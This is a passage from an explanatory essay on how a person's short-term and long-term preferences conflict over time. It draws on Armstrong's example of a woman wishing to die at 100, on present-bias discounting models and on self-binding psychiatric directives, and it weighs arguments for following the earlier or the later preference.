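# Conflicts between a person's short-term and long-term preferences, and how to resolve them

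## How one person's preferences can conflict across time

People often prefer one thing while an event is far away and another when it is close. For example, a smoker may decide in March to quit in April, then in April put it off until May. Such conflicts matter to ethics, the philosophy of action and welfare economics (the branch of economics that studies what makes people better or worse off), because all three use the idea that what is good for a person depends at least partly on her preferences. If those preferences differ over time, someone has to decide which ones count. Writers have explored four answers: follow the long-term preference, follow the short-term preference, give some weight to the preferences of every period, or consult the person's meta-preference (her preference about which preferences to have or act on).

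In *Humans are not agents*, Stuart Armstrong imagines a person who prefers not to live beyond a hundred, but who also wants to be alive next year and will predictably want the same thing every year of her life. Neither wish is strange, but they conflict because if she gets another year whenever she wants one, she will live past a hundred. Armstrong sees two ways to resolve the conflict, one in favour of the short term ("live forever") and one in favour of the long term ("die after a century").

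Armstrong presents the case as an example of how humans are not idealised agents. An idealised agent is a decision-maker whose choices all serve one stable, consistent ranking of outcomes. The ranking can be complex, and it can place a high value on youth or a low one on extreme old age, but it can't change merely because time passes. If an idealised agent were asked at 40 and again at 100 whether death at 100 is better than death at 101, she would give the same answer unless she had learned something in between. Armstrong's person gives two different answers. At 40 she might sign an instruction to refuse treatment after her hundredth birthday, and at 100 she would tear it up, undoing her earlier choice. Armstrong is interested in AI systems that learn people's preferences while helping them, and he adds a variation in which the person's final view depends on which of two philosophers she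 meets first.

### When a person holds a preference, and what it is about

The phrase "short-term preference" conflates when a person holds a preference with how far away the thing she wants is. Here, a short-term preference is about what happens now or soon, and a long-term preference is about the distant future or a life as a whole. A person can hold both at the same time. At 40, Armstrong's person has a short-term preference for reaching 41 and a long-term preference against reaching 101, and these do not conflict. But at 100 she will have a short-term preference for reaching 101, which conflicts with the long-term preference she had at 40 because the two rank the same year of her life differently.

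In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), the economist Robert Strotz considers the pleasure of drinking champagne next September 26. He may care about that date because it is a certain number of weeks away, or because it is his birthday. The weight he gives to the champagne will change as the day approaches if the distance matters, but not if only the calendar date does. Armstrong's person cares about both kinds of thing. Her wish to die by a hundred concerns a fixed age, whereas her wish for another year always concerns the next twelve months, whatever her age. The two wishes are compatible for decades, but they conflict on her hundredth birthday, when living another year would take her past a hundred.

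### Contradiction, inconsistency over time and a change of values

Armstrong describes the person in his example as having a contradiction between long-term and short-term preferences. A reader of his post objected to the word "contradiction", pointing out that a rational agent can want to live at least one more year and also want not to live past 100. If she is 40 now and dies at 90, she gets both. These preferences are compatible even though they will have changed by the time she is very old. That change only gives her a reason to influence her later self, so that what she wants now is more likely to happen.

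The objection is right about every birthday before the hundredth. A strict contradiction requires someone to prefer death at 100 to death at 101, and death at 101 to death at 100, at the same moment. The hundredth birthday is less clear, because Armstrong does not say what happens to the woman's old wish. She may still feel it while wanting another year. But people often have competing desires and still form an overall preference, as when someone wants both to eat cake and to keep to a diet, but on balance wants the cake. At 40, she may have preferred overall to die at 100, and now she may prefer overall to die at 101.

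Her preferences are time-inconsistent, meaning that they rank the same dated options differently as time passes, even though she has learned nothing new. If she expected to be ill at 100 but finds herself in good health, a change in her plans doesn't show time inconsistency, because an idealised agent who learned this would revise her plans too.

An ordinary change of values is harder to tell apart from time inconsistency, since it too can occur without any new fact. Suppose that at 70 she comes to believe that every human life is sacred for as long as it lasts. She will then want to reach both 101 and 110, because her new conviction applies to near and distant years alike. In the kind of time inconsistency discussed here, the new preference covers only the near future. At 100 she wants the coming year, but she may think about the years after it just as she did at 40. She could also have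 foreseen this switch, whereas people seldom foresee a conversion. Strotz draws the same distinction when he says that a man rationally drops yesterday's best plan although neither his knowledge nor (in any unexpected way) his tastes have changed; he now measures distance in time from a later date.

### How discounting produces a reversal

Economists describe a person's attitude to the future with weights. Let u(t) stand for how good period t is for her. The standard model, exponential discounting, adds up the periods from the present onwards and shrinks each by a constant proportion:

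U(t) = u(t) + δ·u(t+1) + δ²·u(t+2) + …

Here δ is a number above 0 and no greater than 1. With δ = 0.9, next year counts 90 per cent as much as this year, and the year after counts 81 per cent as much. A person who discounts like this is impatient but consistent, because each year has 0.9 times the weight of the year before it, whenever she compares them. In Strotz's illustration, the relative importance of 1957 and 1958 is the same in 1957 as it was in 1956, so when 1957 comes the person confirms the plan she made a year earlier. Strotz also proved that, among people who weight future satisfactions by their distance from the present, only those who discount at a constant rate will keep to their original plans whenever they reconsider them. Any other pattern of weights can lead a person to abandon a plan even when everything has gone as she expected. Strotz believed that nobody had analysed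 this problem before, though he credited Allais, Hayek and Samuelson with touching on it.

The best-known alternative adds a single number to the exponential model. Phelps and Pollak proposed it in 1968, and O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, use it to study procrastination. With the present period written first, it comes to this:

U(t) = u(t) + β·[δ·u(t+1) + δ²·u(t+2) + …]

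If β = 1, the formula reduces to exponential discounting. If β is below 1, the person has a present bias, meaning she gives extra weight to the present by multiplying the value of everything later by β. When she compares two future dates, β applies to both, so it doesn't affect which she prefers. Once the earlier date arrives, β applies only to the later one.

If β = 0.6 and δ = 1, a person offered a benefit of 100 today or 130 tomorrow counts the 100 in full and the 130 as 78, so she takes the 100. Offered 100 in 30 days or 130 in 31 days, she counts them as 60 and 78, so she chooses to wait for the 130. Thirty days later, even if she has learned nothing new and nothing else has changed, the comparison is again 100 against 78, and she reverses her choice. Similarly, virtually everyone asked on February 1 would rather do seven hours of an unpleasant task on April 1 than eight hours on April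 15, but O'Donoghue and Rabin, who give this example, think most of us are apt to put the work off when April 1 arrives.

Researchers often infer such reversals from answers people give on a single day, but the inference depends on a further assumption. In *Time Consistency*, Halevy (2015) distinguishes three properties. Preferences are stationary if, on a given day, the ranking of two dated rewards depends only on the rewards and the gap between them, not on how far off they are. They are time-invariant if the person applies the same rule every day, measuring from that day. They are time-consistent if her ranking of the same dated rewards never changes. Any two of these properties imply the third. Suppose someone prefers 100 to a later 130 when the 100 is available today, but prefers the 130 when the 100 is a month away. Her preferences are not stationary, but we can conclude that she will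 change her mind only if we also assume time invariance. A man who prefers one glass of champagne on his birthday to two the day after, but would take the two glasses in any other week, also violates stationarity, yet he will still prefer the one glass when his birthday comes. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes the same point with a preference about having wine on a particular day.

Halevy therefore questioned first-year students at the University of British Columbia twice. They chose between $10 (or $100) and a payment one week later that ranged from slightly less to about a tenth more. The earlier payment was immediate in some questions and four or five weeks away in others. When those weeks had passed, the students made the delayed choice again, now with the earlier payment available immediately. Of the 176 students whose answers he analysed across the two experiments, more than half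 were time-consistent, though only about three-quarters of these had stationary preferences. About half of those who changed their minds also had stationary preferences, so present bias as β describes it cannot explain their reversals. Halevy suggests that the present may appeal partly because a payment today is certain, and that people may not foresee when they will need cash. Choices about small sums over a few weeks are very different from decisions about how long to live, but the results are still a reason to treat β as one possible cause of time inconsistency rather than as equivalent to it.

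### A model of the hundred-year case

The same formula can reproduce Armstrong's example, here with invented numbers. Suppose that a treatment keeps a woman alive and that on each birthday she decides whether to renew it for a year. Each year before her hundredth birthday is good for her, and each year after it is worth −3. Death is worth −5 whenever it is imminent, because of the dread it brings. She has β = 0.3 and δ = 1. The table shows how she values four plans at 40 and at 100, leaving out the years before 100, which all the plans share.

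| Age at death | Value seen from 40 | Value seen from 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −1.5 | −5 |
| 101 | −2.4 | −4.5 |
| 102 | −3.3 | −5.4 |
| 110 | −10.5 | −12.6 |

At 40, everything in the table lies in the future, so β shrinks all of it equally. She has to face death at some point, so every plan includes the −5. The plans differ only in the number of bad years, and she prefers none.

At 100, death is no longer distant under the first plan, so it counts for the full −5. If she renews the treatment once, she lives through a year worth −3 and moves death into the future, where it counts for 0.3 × −5 = −1.5. The total is −4.5, slightly better than −5. Ten more years would bring one bad year now (−3), nine later ones (0.3 × −27 = −8.1) and a distant death (−1.5), for a total of −12.6. So she wants one more year but rejects ten. She even rejects two, because the second adds another bad year without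 making death count for any less.

With these payoffs, the result holds for any β between 0.25 and 0.4, which is a strong present bias. She wants one more year only if β is below 0.4, and she rejects two only if β is above 0.25. The model would not fit a person who enjoyed life after a hundred or did not mind the approach of death. It also takes her wish to die by a hundred at face value. Some readers of Armstrong's post refused to do so, arguing that people who say such things are only picturing illness and decline.

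### Does wanting another year amount to wanting to live forever?

When a reader asked how the short-term preference could mean "live forever", Armstrong answered that this follows by induction from wanting, every day, to live until tomorrow. The philosopher Thomas Nagel had reasoned similarly in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). He writes that, given a simple choice between living another week and dying in five minutes, he would always choose the week, and he concludes by "a version of mathematical induction" that he would be glad to live forever.

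Wanting at every date to live one more year does not entail wanting, at any date, to live all the years. A proof by mathematical induction would start from the woman's wish, today, to be alive in one year. It would also need the step that if she wants, today, to be alive in some number of years, she also wants, today, to be alive one year after that. This step does not follow from her wanting another year on each birthday, because what she will want on later birthdays can differ from what she wants now for those distant years. The woman in the table is a counterexample. At 100 she wants to reach 101, and at 101 she will want to reach 102, but at 100 she would rather die at once than live to 102.

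The induction does work for some people. Suppose someone's preferences are time-consistent and on every birthday she will prefer another year to immediate death. Because her rankings do not change, she already prefers death at 102 to death at 101, death at 103 to death at 102, and so on. If her ranking is also transitive, she prefers any later death to any earlier one. (Showing that she prefers an endless life would take another assumption, since no finite number of steps reaches it.) But such a person could never have wanted, at 40, to die by 100. The argument works for an idealised agent, and Armstrong introduced the person in his example as someone who is not idealised.

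Nagel may still be glad to live forever. He regards death as a great curse, palatable only if we know that by dying we prevent a greater evil. Someone with that view presumably wants the distant weeks now as well as the near one. In that case, his view of death supports the conclusion that his choice about the coming week does not support on its own.

Armstrong's claim is accurate as a forecast, however. If somebody grants the woman's wish on every birthday, she will live for as long as the treatment works. "Live forever" is then a fair description of where granting the yearly wish leads, even though she never wishes for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes the general problem that a series of choices can serve a person's concerns badly even though each choice seems well suited to them. Ten granted wishes bring the woman to 110. She ranks that outcome below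 death at 100 both when she is 40 and on the day she makes the first of the ten choices.

### Why someone who means to stop next year keeps postponing

On her hundredth birthday, the woman most prefers to renew the treatment once and let it lapse at 101, and she may sincerely intend to do so. But at 101 death is imminent again, and another year would again move it into the future, so renewing still comes to −4.5 and stopping to −5. She renews and makes a new plan to stop at 102. She reaches 110 without ever deciding to live that long, by deciding ten times to live one more year and believing each time that it will be the last.

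She keeps going because she wrongly predicts her own behaviour. Economists often model such a person as a sequence of temporal selves, each of which is the person in one period, with the preferences she has then. (Using this model doesn't require believing that she is several people.) O'Donoghue and Rabin call a person naive if she believes that her future selves will share her present preferences, and sophisticated if she knows that they will be biased towards their own present. In their example, someone must write a report on one of the next four Saturdays and miss that day's film. The films get better each week and are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to her, and β is one half.

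A person without present bias writes the report on the first Saturday and misses the worst film. The naive person gives future losses half weight, so on the first Saturday she compares a loss of 3 now with 2.5 for next week's loss of 5, and goes to the cinema. She goes again on the second Saturday (5 against 4) and the third (8 against 6.5), then writes the report on the fourth and misses the film she most wanted to see. The sophisticated person writes it on the second Saturday, one week late, because she knows she would give in on the third. Waiting would therefore mean a loss of 13 two weeks later, which even at half weight is worse than a loss of 5 today.

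The same reasoning changes the outcome in the lifespan model. Suppose the treatment cannot keep anyone alive past 120 and the woman is sophisticated. At 119 she would renew for the one remaining year. At 118 she knows that renewing would lead her to live to 120, and since a two-year delay is worth −5.4 to her, she would stop. At 117 she can rely on stopping at 118, so she would renew. Her choice keeps alternating at each earlier age, so at 100 she lets the treatment lapse. If the limit were 121, she would stop at 101. In both cases she delays by at most a year, while a naive woman with the same preferences keeps renewing until the limit. When the limit is 120, the sophisticated woman may still want one more year at 100, and would take it if she could be sure of stopping at 101. She turns it down because she knows she would renew again.

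It is unclear how closely real people resemble either the sophisticated or the naive type. O'Donoghue and Rabin find signs of both. People pay for alcohol clinics and join savings clubs that lock up their money, which would be pointless if they trusted their later selves, but they also repeatedly fail to quit smoking while predicting that they will have the willpower tomorrow. The model predicts that naive people procrastinate more. In *Sophisticated and naïve procrastination*, Cerrone and Lades (2017) tested this directly by sorting participants into types and having them carry out a task on one of three dates. The sophisticated participants did it significantly later than the naive ones. Naivety explains how someone could postpone a task for decades without ever intending to, but awareness of the problem may not be enough to cure it.

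Strotz described two options for a person who foresees the problem. She can restrict her own later choices in advance, as Odysseus did when he had his men tie him to the mast. Strotz called this precommitment, and later writers call it self-binding. Or she can choose the best plan among those she knows she will follow, as the sophisticated woman does at 100. Strotz saw nothing clearly irrational in being at odds with oneself over time, as long as one takes the conflict into account. He was much less sure what an outsider should conclude about the person's good. He asked whether a man's earlier or later wishes should prevail if he sets up an irrevocable trust and then tries to revoke it.

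## The case for following the long-term preference

People who side with the earlier wish in a case like Strotz's trust usually appeal to prudence, which in philosophy means concern for one's own good over the whole of one's life. They think a person tends to give the present moment too much importance, and that a plan she made in advance corrects for this. Philosophers have long defended the first claim, but the second needs a separate argument.

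### The argument from prudence

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick gave the classic statement in *The Methods of Ethics* (seventh edition, 1907): "Hereafter as such is to be regarded neither less nor more than Now." He meant that the date of a good is not in itself a reason to prefer it. Other differences between present and future goods can still justify a preference. A present pleasure may be more certain than a future one, and someone who expects to be richer in ten years may get more out of a week then than a week now. But if two headaches would be equally painful and are equally certain, the fact that one comes later is no reason to prefer it.

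John Rawls held in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that a rational person has an impartial concern for all parts of her life, so he thought she should choose a plan that gives her later self no grounds to blame her earlier one, however things turn out. Thomas Nagel made a similar argument about reasons in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). Someone who will be in Rome in six weeks will have a reason to speak Italian when she gets there. Nagel thinks this gives her a reason to start learning now, even if she has no present desire to. To deny this, she would have to treat the present as special rather than as one time among others in her life.

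### From equal concern to the long-term preference

Sidgwick's principle does not by itself favour the long-term preference. It is about goods and harms, such as headaches and years of life, whereas the conflict in Armstrong's example is between preferences that a woman holds at different ages. She could give goods and harms the same weight whenever they occur and still think that what she wants at 100 matters as much as what she wanted at 40.

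Equal concern supports giving priority to the long-term preference only if people judge more impartially from a distance. This is built into the β model. If we set β to 1 in the lifespan example, deaths at 100, 101, 102 and 110 are worth −5, −8, −11 and −35, which matches the woman's ranking at 40. Her ranking at 100 differs only because the same dread counts for less when it is a year away. Sidgwick thought this kind of difference irrational, so a prudent person would trust the ranking made at 40.

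Outside the model, long-term preferences can also be biased towards the present. Consider a smoker of 20 who says that she doesn't care what happens to her after 60, because 60 is so far away. She may hold this preference steadily for decades, yet it violates Sidgwick's principle more than most cravings do. Even perfectly consistent preferences can have this bias. A person who discounts each year at a constant δ of 0.95 never reverses her plans, but she gives a year of her life sixty years from now less than 5 per cent of the weight of this one. Prudence supports whichever preference depends less on mere nearness in time, which is often but not always the long-term one.

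### The long-run criterion

Economists make a version of the argument that takes no position on rationality. O'Donoghue and Rabin judge a person's welfare by long-run utility, which is the formula for present bias with β set to 1. The criterion keeps δ, so it still permits the steady discounting that Sidgwick rejected. In their example of the report and the four films, δ is 1. The naive person loses 13 by this standard when she could have lost only 3, although each postponement looks worthwhile to her at the time.

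Economists normally take people's tastes as given, but in *Doing It Now or Later*, O'Donoghue and Rabin argue for dropping β because economists use present bias to represent self-control problems, in which people pursue immediate gratification from day to day. They think the natural standpoint for judging such behaviour is one from which no day is the present. They therefore imagine a period 0, in which the person has no decision to make and looks ahead to all the later periods.

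O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015), in *Present Bias*, imagine Johnny, who cares 1 per cent more about today than about tomorrow. If he applied the same rate to every pair of neighbouring days, he would care about 40 times as much about today as about the same day next year, and nobody is that impatient. So the extra 1 per cent must apply only to today, and when tomorrow comes he will give it to that day instead. O'Donoghue and Rabin use the calculation as evidence that present bias exists, but it also supports the case for ignoring the bias. Johnny gives the extra weight to a day only while he is in it, which makes it hard to see as his considered view about which days matter.

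O'Donoghue and Rabin's main defence of the long-run criterion in that paper is the more practical one that it often leads to the same conclusions as asking whether an option is better by the person's preferences at every point in time. They acknowledge that economists have not agreed on a criterion, and they ask anyone who uses one to check whether the conclusions hold under others. Their defence shows that an economist can often recommend what the long-run criterion favours without settling whether present bias is a mistake, though it falls well short of showing that it is one.

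### Why this is different from obeying the earliest self

Critics often confuse the long-run criterion with deference to a person's first self. Caliendo and Findley (2014), in *Commitment and Welfare*, trace part of this confusion to the term "time-zero utility", which economists use variously for the preferences of the actual first self, of an exponential discounter, or of someone who does not discount at all.

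The actual first self favours her own present. Suppose she has a cake to eat over three days, with β = 0.5 and δ = 1, and her enjoyment grows with the logarithm of how much she eats in a day, so each further slice adds less. She would then divide the cake in proportion to the weights she gives the days, which on the first day are 1, 0.5 and 0.5. She would like to eat half the cake at once and commit herself to a quarter on each of the other days, but by the long-run criterion she should eat a third each day. The difference matters little when there are many periods. If the cake had to last a year, she would plan to eat twice as much on the first day as on any other, but the remaining 364 days would get almost exactly what they get under the long-run criterion. Caliendo and Findley find the same for savings plans, where the first self's plan and the long-run plan differ much only if β is unrealistically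 low or the model has very few periods.

The two rules can also conflict when a person's forecasts are wrong or her tastes change. The earliest self's wishes depend on what she expects and likes at the time, while the long-run criterion counts how good each period actually is for the person who lives through it. Suppose a student plans at 20 to spend her sixties sailing, then develops severe seasickness. If we defer to her earliest self, she should still sail, but by the long-run criterion she should not, because sailing would make her sixties worse.

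### The objection that the planner serves people who no longer exist

*Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2002) attacks the practice of judging policies by the preferences people had at the start, in period 0. Its example is a study in which Gruber and Kőszegi used this standard to calculate the best cigarette taxes for smokers and concluded that smokers would gain from high taxes. Smokers voting now may oppose such a tax, and Gul and Pesendorfer remark that the self who would benefit, the one from period 0, is "long dead". In a later paper they complain of a planner "forever guarding the perceived interests of the nonexistent former selves".

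This criticism applies fairly to anyone who would satisfy the first self because she came first, but the long-run criterion adds up only the periods still to come, so a former self gains nothing from it. When a smoker cuts down today, the person who gains is the same smoker in twenty years. The argument for protecting the later smoker doesn't depend on present bias. One test economists use for policies with winners and losers is whether the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. In *Internalities and Paternalism*, Rasmusen (2012) applies this test to one person's selves at different times. He finds that it can justify banning a vice whether or not the person's preferences are time-inconsistent, provided that she cannot borrow as much as she would like.

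Gul and Pesendorfer also object that the approach cuts welfare off from choice. If a model implies that smokers would be better off with a tax and the smokers then vote it down, they want to count this as evidence against the model. Someone who uses period-0 utility can carry on regardless. They propose instead that people's preferences do not change over time, but cover the options a person has as well as the one she takes. The value of a set of options B is

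U(B) = max [u(c) + v(c)] − max v(c)

with both maxima taken over the options c in B. Here u measures how good an option is when it is the only one available, and v measures how tempting it is. Suppose that not smoking has u = 10 and v = 0, and smoking has u = 4 and v = 8. With no cigarettes in the house, the smoker's situation is worth 10. With cigarettes in the house she smokes, because 12 beats 10, and her situation is worth 12 − 8 = 4. If smoking had a v of only 5, she would abstain, but the effort would cost her 5. In this model a man who vows to give up and then accepts a cigarette that somebody unexpectedly offers him has not changed his mind. He would still rather that nobody had offered it.

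A planner who accepts this view may remove a temptation if the person would choose to have it removed. But the person's answer depends on when the planner asks. A smoker might welcome a cigarette tax before she is tempted and reject the same tax with a cigarette in reach, and Gul and Pesendorfer treat each answer as correct about her welfare in the situation she faces. Defenders of the long-run criterion will reply that the second answer does not refute them, because they dispute that people reveal what is good for them when they choose under temptation. Still, their position has the real drawback that they can overrule a person's choice at the moment she makes it, and she cannot prove them wrong by choosing differently.

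### The question of why the first self should decide

Ariel Rubinstein stated a simpler criticism in 2006: "why should the utility of the first self be the basis for welfare considerations?" Caliendo and Findley, who quote him, say he was reporting the criticism and does not share it.

One reply is that many later selves agree with the first. The woman in the lifespan model keeps the ranking she had at 40 on every birthday up to her ninety-ninth, and disagrees only when she has to decide. If her view at 40 has authority because she is not yet involved, her views at 41 and 75 have it for the same reason. But being uninvolved can also make someone a worse judge. At 40 she is calm because she does not have to die that day, and for the same reason she may not understand what she is asking of herself.

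Caliendo and Findley offer a different reply, based on regret. In their model of saving, a person of 50 who has kept to her original plan would like to save less from now on. But if she could also change the past, she would have saved more than the plan required. She departs from the plan because her earlier saving is done and she can now spend some of it. They also prove that, with enough decision points, every self can prefer the original plan to what people do without commitment. So the later selves may have reason to be grateful for the first self's plan, even though each of them would abandon it if she could.

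### Self-binding directives in bipolar disorder

Psychiatry offers the strongest practical case for following an earlier preference. Bipolar disorder brings episodes of mania or depression, usually with periods of good health between them. A person who has been through several episodes may know that she will refuse treatment in the next one, and that refusing could do her great harm. While she is well, she can sign a self-binding directive, also called a Ulysses contract, instructing clinicians to treat her when she is ill even if she refuses. The objection about former selves has little force here, because the person who signed the directive will return, in a few weeks or months if the treatment works, and live with the results.

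*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 932 people who said they had a clinical diagnosis of bipolar disorder. They answered an online questionnaire that the charity Bipolar UK emailed to the 20,134 people on its mailing list in the autumn of 2017. The researchers asked whether it was a good idea for someone's advance care plan to be respected during an episode of illness even if she no longer agreed with it. Seventy-seven per cent said definitely or probably yes, 13 per cent were undecided and 10 per cent said no. The researchers then analysed the reasons that 565 of the respondents had written down. In this smaller group, 82 per cent were in favour, 62 per cent had been in hospital for their mental health, and about a third had been there under compulsion.

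Of those in favour, 89 per cent gave the reason that illness distorts their thinking. One said that she wants to die when depressed but not when well. Another described coming out of episodes "extraordinarily grateful" not to have committed suicide, only for the same plans to return in the next episode and seem like true desires. Far fewer mentioned getting treatment sooner (13 per cent) or feeling in control (8 per cent), though one person who already used such an arrangement said that it gave them back power.

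Among the 65 people who rejected the idea and gave reasons, about half had practical worries, such as a plan going out of date or a controlling family influencing it. Forty per cent thought their judgement during an episode could be valid, and the same proportion feared losing rights or respect. One wrote that even when mad she was still human and had the right to make decisions, "even if they are bad ones". Another enjoyed being manic, got important things done while manic, and expected a psychiatrist to press for treatment anyway.

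These figures probably overstate the support. Only 5.61 per cent of the mailing list completed a questionnaire, counting carers as well as patients, and those who gave reasons were mostly white, female and well educated. *Why have I not been told about this?*, an earlier paper on the same survey, reports that people who trusted mental health services were more interested in binding themselves, and such people may also be more willing to answer a charity's email. The question began by saying that some people think a self-binding statement is a good idea, and it did not mention compulsory treatment, so people could have agreed while thinking mainly of treatments they wanted to avoid. Even so, the survey makes it hard to argue that doctors want directives like these and patients do not. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities has called for an end to all involuntary psychiatric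 treatment, but it also supports people's right to plan ahead, which many respondents wanted to use to arrange involuntary treatment for themselves.

Some countries give these directives legal force. The Netherlands has had rules for them since 2008, and its Compulsory Mental Health Care Act, in force since January 2020, provides for a "self-binding declaration". The patient draws it up with her psychiatrist while she can judge her own interests, and describes the circumstances in which she wants compulsory care and what the care should be. A court must authorise the care before clinicians can impose it. In England and Wales, where most of the people in the survey lived, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 lets adults refuse particular treatments in advance but does not let them arrange for one to be imposed.

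Gergel and colleagues found that most people who answered the survey, whether for or against such directives, assumed that clinicians would override a refusal only once illness had taken away the person's ability to make the decision. Some ethicists have proposed going further and applying a directive because it expresses a person's long-term values, even if she can still decide for herself when the time comes. The survey does not support following long-term preferences that broadly. On the view most respondents assumed, the earlier preference prevails because the person has lost the ability to decide by the time she expresses the later one, not because it is older or concerned with the distant future.

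### Whether prudence requires the woman to die at 100

If whoever is in charge of treatment simply follows the long-term preference, the woman in Armstrong's example dies at 100. She is lucid and asking to live, and the treatment would work. Most people will find this much harder to accept than a cigarette tax or a hospital admission.

In the lifespan model, the long-run criterion recommends letting the treatment lapse, because postponing the dread gains nothing and the extra year is worth −3. But if the year from 100 to 101 were worth +1 to her, death at 101 would be worth −4 and death at 100 would be worth −5 by the same criterion, so she should renew. Her wish at 40 matters only as a forecast of how good very old age would be, and by 100 she has much better evidence about that than she had at 40.

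Sidgwick's principle therefore counts against only one motive for renewing the treatment, which is to put off an unavoidable dread until next year. If she wants the year because her great-granddaughter is getting married in June, she isn't favouring the present over the future, and caring equally about every part of her life gives her no reason to give up the year.

We also have to know what makes a year good or bad for someone, and philosophers of prudence disagree about this. Sidgwick thought that a person's good consists in pleasant states of mind, so for him the extra year is bad only if it would contain more suffering than pleasure. If her good instead consists in getting what she wants, we need to know which of her wants determine the value of the year. That was the original question, and setting β to 1 does not answer it.

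Rawls's and Nagel's versions may even count against the long-term preference. A plan that has her die while she is asking for another year hardly seems like one she could accept without complaint at 100. Nagel discusses a young man who values risk and spontaneity but expects to care about security and status by his mid-thirties. If he thinks his present tastes matter simply because they are his, he has to say the same of his later ones, so it is prudent for him to keep a respectable life within reach. By the same reasoning, a woman of 40 who believes people should live as long as they want has a reason to make sure the treatment will be available at 100. She can consistently plan to thwart her later wish only if she believes a life beyond 100 is bad for her whatever she comes to want, and her plan is then justified only to the extent that this belief is.

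The comparison with bipolar disorder fails at the same point. A patient treated against her will usually recovers and can then tell her doctors whether they were right. If the woman dies on her hundredth birthday, she can't later thank anyone or object. Unlike most of the people who favoured self-binding directives, she also has no illness to explain why she now disagrees with her earlier self. English law treats the two cases differently too. Under the Mental Capacity Act, an advance refusal of treatment applies only once the person can no longer decide for herself, so whatever the woman signed at 40 would not stop her doctors from treating her at 100 if she was lucid and wanted to go on living.

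## The case for following the short-term preference

A doctor who keeps treating a lucid 100-year-old woman because she asks for it is following her short-term preference. Most people would think the doctor is right, but it is less obvious why a wish about a single year should override one she held for sixty years about her whole life. The philosopher Derek Parfit argues from what a person has reason to do, and the economist Robert Sugden argues from what she would want to be free to do. Both arguments support acting on what a person wants now, which is not always her short-term preference.

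### What a person has reason to do now

Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) contrasts two theories of rationality. According to the self-interest theory, each person has most reason to do whatever would be best for her over her whole life. According to the simplest version of the present-aim theory, she has most reason to do whatever would best fulfil the desires she has when she acts. Stronger desires count for more, though several weaker ones together can outweigh the strongest. A second version is based on what she would want at that time if she knew the relevant facts and were thinking clearly. Parfit defends a third, the critical version, according to which some desires are irrational even in a well-informed and clear-headed person. Such desires do not in themselves give her a reason to act. His example is someone who simply wants to suffer great pain at some future time, knowing that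 he will hate it and gain nothing.

In present-aim theory, "present" describes when a person has a desire, not what the desire is about. Parfit imagines being in agony that will end forever in one minute. If he presses a button, the agony will stop at once but return within a few minutes and last for fifty years. Someone who cared only about his current state of mind would press the button. Parfit calls that view absurd, and a present-aim theorist can agree, because a person in agony usually also wants, right now, not to suffer for the next fifty years.

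The theory therefore supports the woman's long-term preference for as long as it is what she most wants. At 40 she wants to die by 100, so she has most reason to sign the refusal of treatment and make it hard to revoke. At 100 she wants another year, so she has most reason to tear the refusal up. Similarly, a smoker who cares more at breakfast about her lungs than about her next cigarette has reason to throw the packet away, and by lunchtime she may have reason to buy another. (A defender of the critical version could deny this last claim by arguing that the craving is irrational.)

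Parfit's main argument against the self-interest theory is that it treats people and times differently. In *Rationality and Time*, Parfit (1984) imagines a man called Proximus, who cares more about the near future simply because it is near. He often postpones a pain even though he knows this will make it worse. The natural objection is that a pain is no less painful for being further away. Parfit thinks this is by far the best objection to Proximus, but he points out that a self-interest theorist cannot use it, because someone else's pain is no less painful than mine, and yet the theory lets me care less about it. If it can matter who feels a pain, Proximus may ask why it can't matter when. A person deciding what to do is asking what *she* should do *now*, and Parfit thinks a theory should treat the person and the time alike.

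He also imagines a patient who wakes in hospital, unable to remember whether he had ten hours of very painful surgery yesterday or will have one hour of it later today. Most people in his place would hope they had already had the ten hours. If that hope isn't irrational, the timing of a pain can matter in itself, contrary to Sidgwick's principle. A defender of Sidgwick might accept a difference between past and future but not between the near and distant future, but would then have to explain why only the first is allowed.

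Even if this argument succeeds, it need not lead to the present-aim theory. As Rabinowicz (2016) summarises it, we should be partial both to ourselves and to the present, or to neither, and Parfit himself chose neither. Someone who follows him must care about everyone's good at every time, so her own present wishes have no special standing. Robert Adams (1989) doubts that the self-interest theorist has a problem to solve, because he sees no special need for an argument that it matters who suffers but not when. He says that Parfit gives no argument that pain matters in a way that the smell of eucalyptus does not, and that we end up relying on intuition for both claims.

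Parfit's discussion of past desires bears more directly on the woman at 100. He imagines that for fifty years his two strongest desires are for Venice to be saved and to be one of its saviours, and that he pays regularly into a fund for the city. Then a new passion takes over and he stops caring about Venice. If a desire counted the same whenever in his life he had it, and counted for more the longer he had it, he might be irrational to stop paying, even though he will never again want Venice saved. Few people would accept that, and it is at least as hard to accept that the woman should die to satisfy a desire she has lost.

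Parfit notes that some desires are conditional on their own persistence. I may want to swim when the moon rises, but only if I still want to swim then. If the woman's wish at 40 was conditional in this way and she no longer has it at 100, dying then would do nothing to fulfil it. If she meant that she should die by 100 whatever she wanted by then, her wish resembles the one about Venice. If she still has the wish at 100, it is one of her present desires and counts according to its strength.

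The present-aim theory concerns a person's own reasons, so a doctor who accepts it still needs a reason to help the woman at 100 rather than follow the instructions she gave at 40. Sugden's argument is more useful here because he asks what people would want others to let them do.

### Keeping opportunities open

In *Taking unconsidered preferences seriously*, Sugden (2005) begins with evidence that people often have no stable preferences to satisfy. He reports that people who face the same choice between two options twice within a few minutes choose differently about a quarter of the time. He also describes an experiment in which Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec played people an annoying noise, then asked whether they would listen again for a sum made from the first three digits of their social security number, so that 356 became $3.56. When then asked for the lowest payment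 they would accept, people with numbers above the median asked for 60 per cent more than those with numbers below it. No single answer looks irrational, and people may have no true price for hearing the noise.

Sugden thinks that satisfying even an arbitrary, unstable preference can matter to the person who has it. He imagines going into a shop for a newspaper on a hot day and seeing chilled cans of a sweet drink. He would like something cold but normally dislikes sweet drinks, so he hesitates, then buys one. If the cans had been on a lower shelf, he would not have bought one. Sugden says he values being able to satisfy his desires as he experiences them, however arbitrary they are, and that this judgement is stable on reflection even though the desire for the drink is not. A critic might ask why he should care about getting something he has no reason to want. Sugden answers that many people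 do care about this and don't think it needs further justification.

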